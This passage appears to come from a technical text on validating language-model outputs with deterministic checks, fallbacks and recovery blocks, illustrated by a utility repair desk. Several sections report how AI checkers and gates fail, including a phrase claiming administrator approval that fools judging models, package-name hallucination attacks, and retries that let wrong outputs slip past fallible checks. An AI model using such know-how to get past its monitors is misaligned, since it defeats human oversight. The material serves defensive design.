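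Restricting a model to valid outputs can also hide its mistakes. A model that misreads the reports might return an invalid fault such as F9, which would appear in the log. If the program allows only valid faults, the same mistake produces a normal-looking list. One remedy is to include an answer that means "I cannot tell." RouteBR lets the model mark a fund or account as unresolved, and the software then asks the customer to clarify.

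### RouteBR: keeping the rules out of the model

RouteBR tests these checks together in the most detail. The model receives a customer's request, the recent conversation, a catalogue of five services and a register of funds and other items. It returns the service that best fits the request, the item the request concerns, and a ranked list of up to three services. It does not receive the customer's permissions or the institution's rules, so it cannot adjust its choice to what they allow.

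Code then checks the model's answer. If the format is wrong or a name is unknown, the model gets one chance to correct the answer but may not change its choice of service. If the answer fails again, the code stops the request. Once an answer passes, the code applies the highest-priority rule that matches, such as one that stops requests from customers whose identity is unverified. If the rules allow the request, the code checks the fund or account and sends the request to the service. Otherwise, it asks the customer to clarify, or it defers, hands off or rejects the request.

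RouteBR never replaces a blocked first choice with the model's second. Suppose a customer asks to sell a fund but lacks permission, and the model ranks the sale first and investment advice second. The rules would allow advice, but RouteBR rejects the request. If it moved down the list, it would be using the ranking to find something the rules permit, even if the customer did not ask for it. The repair desk, by contrast, can safely move on to the next fault because every fault needs a visit eventually.

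The rules are more permissive than the rest of the design because the last one allows anything that no earlier rule has blocked. RouteBR fails closed when it cannot read the model's answer, but it allows requests that violate a new restriction until someone writes a rule for that restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of default in 1975.

Cao and colleagues wrote 600 scenarios based on common patterns in confidential customer requests, and three engineers from the institution reviewed them. The researchers compared RouteBR with two simpler designs in which the model decided the final outcome itself. Only one of the two gave the model the same rules that RouteBR's code applied. All three designs used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

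| Result | RouteBR | Model given the rules | Model without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome in the main test (200 cases) | 97.5% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| Requests wrongly sent to a service | 0 of 166 | 1 of 166 | 127 of 166 |
| Requests wrongly stopped | 1 of 114 | 2 of 114 | 2 of 114 |
| Pairs with both outcomes correct | 37 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The model without the rules chose the right service in 94% of the main cases, so it interpreted most requests correctly. It failed because it forwarded many requests that it should have stopped.

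The difference between RouteBR and the model that had the rules is much smaller, at four cases in 200. If the two designs were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time (p = 0.344). The result of 0 errors against 1 in 166 cases does not reliably distinguish them either, and even with no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. Code cannot guarantee a rate of zero, because the model might misclassify a sale as a request for information. The code would then apply the rules for information requests and might let the sale through.

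The last row of the table comes from 40 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair contained the same request but differed in one fact about the situation, so the system should have allowed one and stopped the other. The model that had the rules got every pair right. RouteBR missed three pairs because its model confused account analysis with looking up information. RouteBR's code correctly allowed or stopped the request in all 80 cases.

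Cao and colleagues also tested RouteBR with parts removed. Without the rules, it sent on all 40 of the paired requests that it should have stopped. In a separate set of 40 cases, they switched off the part that matches funds and accounts to the register, and RouteBR stopped all 22 requests that it should have sent on. These tests mostly confirm that each part works as intended. The second also shows that a system can avoid every unsafe action by stopping all requests, including the ones it should send on.

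The case for keeping the rules in code therefore rests on easier auditing and probably better resistance to manipulation, rather than on accuracy. With RouteBR, an engineer can rerun the checks on a saved model answer, without calling the model, and see which rule decided the outcome. The study did not test resistance to manipulation, but a customer's message that might cause a model to ignore rules in its input cannot alter rules in a separate program. The message could still influence which service the model proposes.

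### How often models fail the checks

In 2025, Tang and colleagues measured how often their compiler had to fall back because every suggestion from the model at a step was invalid. The rate depended heavily on the size of the model. It was 17.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and 10.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 0.2% for two larger open models and 0% for two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.

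Those figures understate how often the small models made mistakes, because one valid suggestion was enough to avoid a fallback. If the DeepSeek model had made three suggestions at each step, with independent errors, a fallback rate of 17.2% would mean that about 56% of its suggestions were invalid. The errors were probably not independent, so the true share may have been lower.

Newer models seldom produce invalid output when the answer is short and the options are few. Cao and colleagues ran RouteBR with six models on 160 cases each, and one of the 960 answers was still invalid after the model had a chance to correct it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* reports a failure rate of 0.06% for a model called Luna. *SSMNBench* (2026) asked 17 models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and 16 always did so, including some with only 4 billion parameters. The other,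 Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed 0.08% of the time. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), where models had to choose from four labels, 1.51% of answers were invalid.

Verma's tests, described earlier, found much higher failure rates, probably in part because they required a strict format. Several of these studies instead searched the reply for one usable value and ignored the text around it.

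A low average fallback rate can also hide a run with many fallbacks. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, models repeatedly estimated a time of day, and the software reused the previous estimate when a request kept failing. The fallback rate averaged at most 3.18% in any group of trials but reached 37.87% in one trial. An alarm based on the average would have missed that trial.

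Long lists of unfamiliar names cause more trouble. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models a table of genes and asked for a ranking. ChatGPT and Gemini returned only genes from the table, but on every run Claude returned 20 that were not in it. Because the error was consistent, comparing answers across runs would not have exposed it, but looking up each name in the table would have caught all 20.

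The choice of closed list also matters. Small coding models sometimes invent software package names, and an attacker can publish a harmful package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. A validator that checks names against the public register would then accept the harmful package. The validator should instead use a list of packages the company has approved.

Passing a failed request to a second model may not help. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested prompts designed to make Llama 3.1 8B invent package names. When that model failed, the software passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which succeeded in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models come from the same family and often invented the same names.

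Even if every output passes these checks, that is little evidence that the answers are right. In the equipment-diagnosis tests from *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, the software could read every reply from both models tested, yet 20 of 1,600 diagnoses gave a potentially dangerous fault a low or medium rating.

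## Wrong outputs that pass validation

A valid-but-wrong output passes every check but is still wrong, like the plausible repair order that left a live line across the road to the school. RouteBR's remaining mistakes were also valid but wrong.

Suppose the utility also supplies gas, and at 07:40 a caller reports a strong smell of gas in the stairwell of a block of flats. The call handler enters it as F7, with severity code 1. The model returns F2, F4, F5, F1, F3, F6, F7. Every open fault appears once, so the validator accepts the list. The crew reaches the gas leak at 13:45, after repairing a street lamp. In the baseline order, the crew would have arrived at 09:45.

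There are 5,040 ways to order seven faults, and the validator accepts them all, including the 720 that put the gas leak last.

### Limiting what the model may change

The desk can reduce the harm from a mistake without detecting it. Suppose its code forbids the model to move a severity 1 fault below its place in the baseline order. F2, F5 and F7 hold the first three places, so they stay there, and the model can rearrange only the other four faults. The programmers can enforce this by having code place those three and asking the model to order the rest. The crew then reaches the gas leak at 09:45, even if the model misreads the report.

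Samani and Atkeson call the range of options a model may choose from its "latitude". A system can restrict latitude only if something other than the model enforces the limit. For a robot, the limit might be a cap on how far one command can move it.

Under the strict rule, the crew again reaches the ventilator fault, F4, too late, at 10:45 at the earliest, because F4 has severity code 2. The model was supposed to help with this kind of case. A looser rule would require only that the three severity 1 faults come somewhere in the first four places.

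| What the model may do | Orders allowed | Latest arrival at the gas leak | Earliest arrival at the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the seven faults in any order | 5,040 | 13:45 | 07:45 |
| Keep severity 1 faults in the first four places | 576 | 10:45 | 07:45 |
| Never move a severity 1 fault down | 24 | 09:45 | 10:45 |

The looser rule permits F2, F7, F4, F5, F1, F3, F6, which is probably the best order available. The crew reaches the gas leak at 08:45 and the ventilator at 09:45, with twenty minutes of battery left. A bad answer can now delay the crew's arrival at the gas leak, but by at most an hour compared with the baseline.

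Neither rule detects an error. An order that puts the ventilator last satisfies both. Both rely on the severity code, so they would not stop the gas leak from being placed too low if the person on the phone had typed 3 by mistake. And if code places the urgent faults itself, the log will contain no record of the model misjudging one.

A team may want to widen the limits as it gains confidence in the model. Samani and Atkeson describe methods that widen the permitted range after successes and narrow it after failures. But where a limit exists for safety, they want evidence about the forbidden choices to come from outside live operation. The utility could run the model on last year's reports and ask experienced dispatchers to judge the orders it produces.

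### Comparing the output with a separate measurement

Some wrong answers conflict with a measurement the system already has. The equipment-diagnosis study mentioned earlier, *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, used NASA's simulated records of jet engines wearing out. A small neural network continuously processed the engine's sensor data, and the software used its predictions to compute an anomaly score, which measures how far the engine has departed from normal behaviour. When a trigger rule fired, the software sent recent data to a language model, which returned a diagnosis and a severity rating.

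Both language models tested, MiniMax-M2.5 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, always produced readable output. A fixed program then graded the content of 1,600 diagnoses. It gave a quarter of a point each for including at least two sensor readings, a list of key indicators, a severity that matched the anomaly score, and a confidence figure in a sensible range. Of these diagnoses, 92.9% scored at least 0.75.

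In the 20 dangerous cases mentioned earlier, the model rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was above 2.0. The study also reports 99 cases of "severity mismatch", which it describes in almost the same way, and does not explain the difference. The rate of understated severity could therefore be about 1% or about 6%.

The proposed remedy is a cross-check that automatically escalates a case if the anomaly score is above 2.0 and the model reports low severity. This can catch a diagnosis that passes validation but is wrong, because the anomaly score does not depend on the language model's output. The study did not test the rule, and as worded it covers "low" ratings but not "medium" ones, so it could still miss some of the 20 cases.

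A second proposal is to send any diagnosis that scores below 0.5 to a person. This would be less useful against this error, because a diagnosis that understates the severity but is otherwise correct still scores 0.75, which the study counts as good.

The cross-check can also be wrong. The 20 cases are disagreements between the language model and the anomaly score, and the score can be high when an engine is healthy. Both use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could make both wrong.

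The repair desk could build a similar check from the callers' words. Code could search each report for terms such as "gas" and "ventilator," and use the baseline if the model put a matching fault in the bottom half of the list. This would catch the misplaced gas leak even if the severity code were wrong. However, the search would also match a report in which the caller said there was no smell of gas.

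### Asking another model to check

A team that has no separate measurement may ask a second model to judge the first one's output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability that a wrong output gets through as the first model's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors the checker accepts. If the desk's model misorders 2% of lists and the checker accepts 30% of the misordered ones, 0.6% of all lists go out misordered.

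The second number has to come from the first model's real mistakes, because a checker might catch every error a tester plants and still accept the errors the first model tends to make.

A model that checks plans gives a weaker guarantee than a program that encodes the rules. The program rejects every plan that breaks one of those rules. The model has only an error rate measured on past cases, and that rate can change with a new prompt, a model update or an unfamiliar kind of input.

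*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports the block-rearranging experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. GPT-4 wrote a plan, judged it, and tried again if it judged the plan invalid, for up to 15 rounds. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid, compared with 88 when an exact checking program called VAL did the judging.

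The 38 in 45 figure probably overstates how often a single check failed, because Valmeekam and colleagues counted only the last plan in each run. Whenever GPT-4 rejected an invalid plan, the software asked for another, so the invalid plans left at the end were mostly ones GPT-4 had accepted. In a larger test on the same kind of puzzle, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the checking model accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (18.55%).

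Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) improved results further in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* by giving the checker the conditions each move requires and telling it to go through the plan one move at a time. With repeated rounds of checking and revision, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About one plan in ten was still wrong, on a task that VAL checks exactly. Those models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger.

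*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested models on harder material and measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model, since one prompt cut GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%.

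Models can also write checking programs instead of judging each output themselves. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this, and GPT-6 Astra did best. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 3.7% to 20.8% of invalid solutions and rejected 29.8% to 78.9% of valid ones. A team that uses a model to write its validator should therefore test the validator on valid outputs as well as invalid ones.

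### Errors the checker shares

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a checker's errors overlap with those of the model it checks. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then each judged answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them, to find out whether the models were simply lenient. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others'. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A checker that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lower figure and about 90% at the higher one.

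A checker that solves the problem afresh, without seeing the original answer, can still miss errors. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the model repeated the error or made a compatible one. A better method had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without knowing which answer it supported. This lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer. Larger models may behave differently, but the same problem could arise at the repair desk, where a model that overlooks the word "gas" in a long report may well overlook it again on a second reading.

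Using another company's model to check outputs should help, though perhaps less than a buyer would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

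Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes. For k models, the formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ). With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes.

Other evidence suggests that models from different companies make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. That may still be more than chance, since two independent checkers that each erred on a tenth of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

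The amount of overlap evidently depends on the task and the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. The second finding is a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring the overlap directly, and notes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the first model did not use. At the desk, a checker with access to the utility's register of customers on medical equipment would probably be more useful than a more capable checker reading the same six or seven reports.

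Repeating the check has limited value for the same reason. Some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass, and these tend to survive the first check. In an example from Han (2026), *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. With a moderate correlation between verdicts (0.3), a wrong answer that has passed once has about a 51% chance of passing again.

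| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks were independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

These calculations come from a mathematical model that assumes the checker never rejects a correct answer. If the checker never catches some errors, the failure rate cannot fall below a certain level. In this example, if it never catches 5% of the wrong answers, at least about 4.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks the team adds. Han concludes that a team should change the kind of model or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same sort.

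### Missed violations and false blocks

A checker that gives a score instead of a verdict lets its operator choose how strict to be. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more bad actions but also stops more good ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that for any given information about a proposed action, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No other rule or extra software can do better without new information.

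Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from a set of security tests for AI agents. The instructions included 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. A calibration procedure used some of the instructions to choose a threshold intended to keep the share of attacks missed below a target, and Ray measured the results on the rest. With Gemma 2 9B and a 10% target, the procedure missed 1.0% of attacks and blocked 78.0% of legitimate instructions. With a 5% target, it blocked every instruction for all 23 models.

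The 5% result probably reflects the small sample more than the models. Half of the 35 attacks is only 17 or 18 examples, and this kind of calibration needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a judge that catches every attack. A team that wants a strict guarantee therefore needs enough known bad cases, which may be hard to collect if they are rare.

Ray also placed gates in front of a working agent for 949 runs each. Attacks succeeded in 45 runs with no gate and in 4 with the stricter gate. But the stricter gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a lighter gate that blocked 12% of calls, attacks succeeded in 30 runs, a reduction that could be due to chance.

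Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. Tests on recorded actions would not reveal this, because the recordings don't include the agent's response to a block.

An attacker may also be able to influence the checker. Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the models judged. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. A caller's report at the repair desk could affect a checking model in the same way, but it cannot affect code that looks only at severity codes.

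### How retries weaken a check

When a check rejects an answer, the natural response is to ask the model for another. Retrying is harmless if the check is exact. The desk's validator, for example, never accepts a list with a missing fault, however many incomplete lists the model sends.

A fallible check behaves differently. Suppose it accepts a wrong candidate with probability α and every candidate the model produces is wrong. The check rejects one candidate with probability 1 − α. If its errors are independent, it rejects all k candidates with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability that at least one wrong candidate passes is therefore:

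1 − (1 − α)^k

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that a system can have a higher error rate than its check when the model is allowed to retry. With α = 0.05, a single wrong output passes 5% of the time, but the probability that at least one passes rises to 0.40 with ten attempts and 0.92 with fifty. This can happen even if the model is not trying to defeat the check, as long as it keeps producing varied answers until one passes.

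The result depends on how the check's errors are related across candidates. If the check makes the same mistake on every candidate or on none, retries make no difference and the probability stays at 0.05. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the probabilities add up to 0.50 over ten attempts.

The formula also describes a hard case, in which the model never finds the right answer. If the desk's model instead gets each list right 90% of the time, independently, and the check accepts every correct list, only about one accepted list in 180 will be wrong, however many retries the desk allows. Retries become dangerous on a morning when the model consistently misreads the gas report, because every new list is another chance for the same mistake to pass the check.

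### Certifying the choices in advance

Wan and colleagues prove that a different arrangement removes the effect of retries. Before considering the model's proposal, the system works out the complete set of actions it will allow. It carries out the proposal if it is in the set and uses the fallback otherwise, and the model has no other way to cause an action.

The system carries out a proposal only if it belongs to the certified set, so an unsafe proposal can take effect only if the set contains an unsafe action. The probability that it does is the same however many proposals the model makes. In the worst case, a model with complete information about the situation proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, so the probability of harm equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. Because this limit holds for any model, engineers can replace the model without repeating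 this part of the safety analysis. They still need to show separately that the fallback is safe.

The system has to certify the set as a whole. If it tests fifty actions separately, each with a 5% chance of wrongly admitting an unsafe one, and admits every action that passes, the probability that the set contains an unsafe action can reach 0.92 or more. Testing each action at 0.1% would keep that probability at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated, but would also exclude more safe actions.

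Wan and colleagues prefer to confine the uncertainty to one step, in which the system estimates which states the equipment could be in. Ordinary code then permits only actions that are safe in all of those states. The code adds no random error, so the remaining risk comes from the estimate and the design of the fallback.

The rule against bypasses excludes shortcuts such as skipping the check whenever the model's reported confidence is high, because a model whose reported confidence was always high would never be checked. But a system can safely use the model's suggestions to narrow the certified set, because removing actions cannot make the set unsafe.

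The looser rule for the repair desk already has this form. Before calling the model, the code can work out the permitted orders, which are the 576 that put every severity 1 fault in the first four places. Even after a hundred retries, an accepted order cannot put the gas leak last. The guarantee covers only what the rule defines as safe, and the rule does not take ventilators into account.

### When the evidence cannot separate safe from unsafe

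Certifying a set requires evidence about the state of the world, and that evidence is sometimes poor. The gate described earlier reads a crew's notes and decides whether the control room may switch a repaired line back on. Switching it on is useful if everybody is clear of the line, but could kill someone if one person is still working on it.

Wan and colleagues prove that any such gate must satisfy ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1. The three quantities are:

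- ᾱ is the highest risk the gate may run, in the dangerous state, of permitting something unsafe.
- β is the highest rate at which the gate may refuse the useful action when it is safe.
- δ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two states. It is 0 if the notes would look the same in both, and 1 if they would always reveal which was which.

Suppose the utility accepts a 5% chance of approving a request in the dangerous state, and the notes distinguish the two states only weakly, with δ = 0.20. The gate's decision can depend only on its observations, so its approval rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher in the safe state than in the dangerous one. It can therefore approve at most 25% of safe requests and must refuse at least 75%. To bring both error rates down to 5%, the utility would need observations with δ of at least 0.90.

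A better model would have the same limit if it were given the same notes. The utility could improve the observations, for example by having the control room phone each member of the crew. It could also leave the line off until a person decides, or permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as sending power to the twelve houses by another route. Or it could rule out the dangerous state by design, by having each worker put a personal padlock on the switch before starting and remove it only when clear of the line. Nobody could then turn the power on while someone was still working, even if the notes were wrong.

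## What makes a deterministic baseline fit to fall back on

The baseline takes over when something else has already gone wrong, so it has to be dependable in ways the model is not. It needs to give an answer for every input, run without the model or its provider, have consequences the operator can accept, use current data, and finish within a known time. The repair desk's baseline simply sorts faults by severity code and then by time of report, yet it fails one of these requirements badly and could easily fail others.

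### Testing the repair desk's rule

Suppose the person on the phone leaves a severity code blank. Many programming languages cannot compare a blank with a number, so the sort would stop with an error and the desk would have no list. The programmers could treat a blank as severity 1, which would sometimes send the crew to a minor fault too early but would keep a dangerous one near the top. They also need a tie-breaker, such as the fault number. Without one, the order of two faults with the same code and time may depend on how the database returns them, and the same faults could produce different lists.

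The rule runs without a model today. It would depend on one if the utility had a language model assign the severity codes, because new faults would have no codes while the model was down. Other shared dependencies are harder to notice, such as a login service that both the model and the baseline use.

The rule fails on its consequences, because the crew reaches the ventilator too late however reliably the sort runs. The utility could add a box for the call handler to tick when someone depends on medical equipment, and treat those faults as severity 1. The order would then be F2, F4, F5, F1, F3, F6, the same order a good model would have proposed. The model would still be useful for dangers that nobody had thought to add a box for.

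The data can also go out of date. If the caller cancels F3 while the model is working, the stored baseline order still includes it, so the validator should also check the current state of each fault in the baseline.

A sort takes milliseconds even with a thousand faults, so running time is no problem. A more ambitious baseline might try every order and choose the one with the least waiting. It would have to check 720 orders for six faults but about 479 million for twelve, so it would be slowest after a storm, when the staff at the desk needed it most. A time limit would solve this if the search started from a complete list and kept the best one found so far.

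Because the rule is deterministic, programmers can test it on saved cases and expect the same results in service. But the rule can pass its tests and still be wrong. The original rule always puts the fenced yard ahead of the ventilator, and a test with this order as its expected answer would always pass.

### Recovery blocks

Recovery blocks are an early and precise version of the same arrangement. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, which first appeared in 1975, aimed to cope with mistakes in a program's design as well as broken hardware. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, explains the steps:

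1. Save the state. The system keeps the old value of each shared variable just before the program first changes it.
2. Run the primary routine, which is the preferred way of doing the job.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result. If it passes, the program continues.
4. If the test fails, or the routine crashes or takes too long, restore the saved values.
5. Run the alternate, a different routine for the same job, and apply the same test. If no alternate passes, the whole block has failed, and any larger block around it restores its own state and tries its own alternate.

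In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program sorts a list of numbers by trying two fast methods and then a slow, simple one. The acceptance test checks that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed, which takes less computation than checking that they are the same numbers. A faulty routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass. The repair desk's validator avoids this mistake by checking that each fault appears exactly once.

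The system discards everything the failed routine did, so the alternate does not need any information about what went wrong. The repair desk's baseline works the same way whether the model's list contained F9 or never arrived.

An alternate may do a less complete job than the primary. Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that a shared acceptance test can therefore be only as strong as the weakest alternate allows. If the desk required every ventilator fault to be in the first three places, the original baseline, which puts F4 fourth, would fail along with a bad model answer, and the crew would have no list. Shrivastava and Akinpelu suggest adding a stricter test for the primary alone. The desk could apply the ventilator rule to the model's list and require only a complete list of open faults from the baseline.

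Adding alternates does little to reduce wrong answers. Suppose each routine gives a wrong result 1% of the time, the test misses a tenth of those, and errors are independent. By Melliar-Smith's formulas, about 0.1% of results will be wrong and undetected whether the block has two routines or ten. A third routine helps only when the test has rejected the first two, which happens about once in 12,000 runs. A team with time to spare would usually do better to improve its validator than to write a second baseline.

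Melliar-Smith also describes a suggestion from NASA staff for improving flight-control software without losing reliability. Engineers would keep a simple, thoroughly checked program as the alternate. Newer versions, which might save fuel or give a smoother ride, would run only as the primary. A utility follows the same plan when it uses a language model as the primary and an established dispatch rule as the alternate.

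Restoring the state is the step that carries over least well. The repair desk's model only returns a list, so there is nothing to restore. But before the validator rejects its plan, an AI agent with tools might email twelve households to say that a crew is coming. Restoring the program's variables will not unsend those emails. The software should hold outgoing messages until the plan passes, or at least be ready to send a correction.

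Other programs may also have acted on the rejected result. At the utility, the stores department might already have loaded the van with parts for the wrong job. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall the "domino effect", in which one error can make several interacting programs lose all ability to recover because they do not coordinate.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

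A fallback is most useful if it succeeds where the primary fails. Melliar-Smith's calculation assumes that the routines fail independently, which the report itself calls unrealistic for some faults.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

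Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the faults to the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

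Their experiment shows that separate authorship is weak evidence of independent failure, though it covered one small problem and they do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. The repair desk's model reads text and its baseline sorts codes, but both depend on the same phone call. If a caller mentions "a funny smell" and the call handler enters severity 3, both may rank a gas leak near the bottom.

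If a team asks a language model to write its baseline, the code may contain the same misunderstanding as the model's own answers. This may become more common as code gets easier to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have led people to experiment again with writing many versions of a program. The team should test the baseline on cases the model gets wrong.

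### Choosing a baseline

| Kind of baseline | Example at the utility | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Sort by severity code, then time | Easy to understand and test | Ignores anything the fields leave out |
| Constant answer | Keep every repaired line off | Needs no data and almost no time | Treats every case alike |
| Last good result | Reuse the 07:45 list | May preserve the model's earlier improvement | Goes out of date |
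| Simpler algorithm | Search for the order with the least waiting | Can weigh several goals | Takes more work to test and may run slowly |

The choice between a constant answer and a simpler algorithm depends mostly on the consequences. Keeping every power line off is a reasonable constant answer because an unnecessary blackout is usually better than electrocuting someone. For dispatch, a constant answer such as "always start with F1" would be absurd. In control systems, the simpler algorithm is often a well-tested controller.

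A smaller language model running on the utility's own computers would keep working during a provider's outage, and with fixed settings it might give repeatable answers. But it can still return an unusable answer, so it also needs a validator and a baseline. It could be the second routine in a recovery block, with the sorting rule as the third.

A dispatcher who read the reports would probably notice the ventilator and might produce a better list than either program, but a human queue has no guaranteed response time, especially in an outage that sends every case to it at once. If dispatchers can review ten lists an hour and forty arrive, the queue grows by thirty an hour. The real baseline is therefore whatever the software does while a case waits. In these examples, the repaired line stays off and the crew follows the sorted list.

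### When a model made the results worse

Many systems do the reverse, using ordinary rules for the easy cases and a model for the rest. *Trace2Policy*, the freight-auditing study described earlier, tested this arrangement. The carrier's system, which has 1,193 lines of code, approves or rejects requests in disputes over damaged goods. By default, it approves any case that its rules cannot resolve. The researchers removed that default and sent the unresolved cases to Claude Opus 4.6.

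| Cases | Sent to the model | Accuracy of code alone | Accuracy with the model | Accuracy of always approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules (993) | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 74.6% |
| Set aside for testing (1,462) | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| A recent week (894) | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 74.6% |

Accuracy fell in all three sets. In two of them, the company would have been right more often if it had approved every request. That would have been a poor policy, because it would never have caught a request that deserved rejection, but its accuracy is a useful minimum for judging a more elaborate system.

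The researchers blame the model's tendency to reject cases, since about three-quarters of the cases deserved approval. In the second set, wrongful rejections rose from 59 to 140. The explanation fits the recent week less well, because wrongful rejections rose by only ten while the system made about 38 more errors. Something else probably went wrong too.

The researchers do not claim that the result applies to other kinds of decision. On a separate set of 139 cases, the code was right 74.1% of the time and Opus without any rules was right 82.7% of the time. In the main test, each set had only one share of cases going to the model, so the table cannot show how accuracy changes as that share rises. The auditors whose decisions served as the correct answers had seen the system's recommendation before recording them, which may have favoured the code.

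Replacing a model with rules does not guarantee an improvement either. When a practitioner replaced the study's 62 written rules with a four-rule decision tree and skipped the usual refinement, accuracy fell to 66.8%, lower than when models had no rules at all.

### Hints for a word game

A crude baseline can be good enough when little depends on it. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes the development of Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game that uses a small language model running on the phone. At first, the model had to invent each puzzle, including the word, category, difficulty and five hints. Between 30% and 50% of the early words had the wrong number of letters. Clearer instructions reduced that to 10–15%, which was still too many.

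Over five days, Oliveira took most of these jobs away from the model. The words now come from prepared lists, so they always have the right length, and the model only writes three hints. Generating a puzzle takes one or two seconds instead of 15 to 30.

If the model fails, the game uses three template hints. In English, they tell the player that the word is something people know, that it can be found in everyday life, and how many letters it has. The first two are nearly useless, and the second would be false for "dragon". But the player can finish the game even if the model never produces a usable answer.

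Oliveira argues that asking for fewer fields also makes valid answers more likely. If each field fails independently with probability p, an answer with n fields is valid with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, cutting the fields from five to two raises the chance of a valid answer from 59% to 81%. The failure rates reported in the study are rougher because they come from one developer's experience rather than a controlled experiment.

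### Giving the model fewer fields

Microsoft engineers applied the same idea more systematically to industrial shift handover reports. Their *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype in which a model received a whole shift log and wrote the whole summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty.

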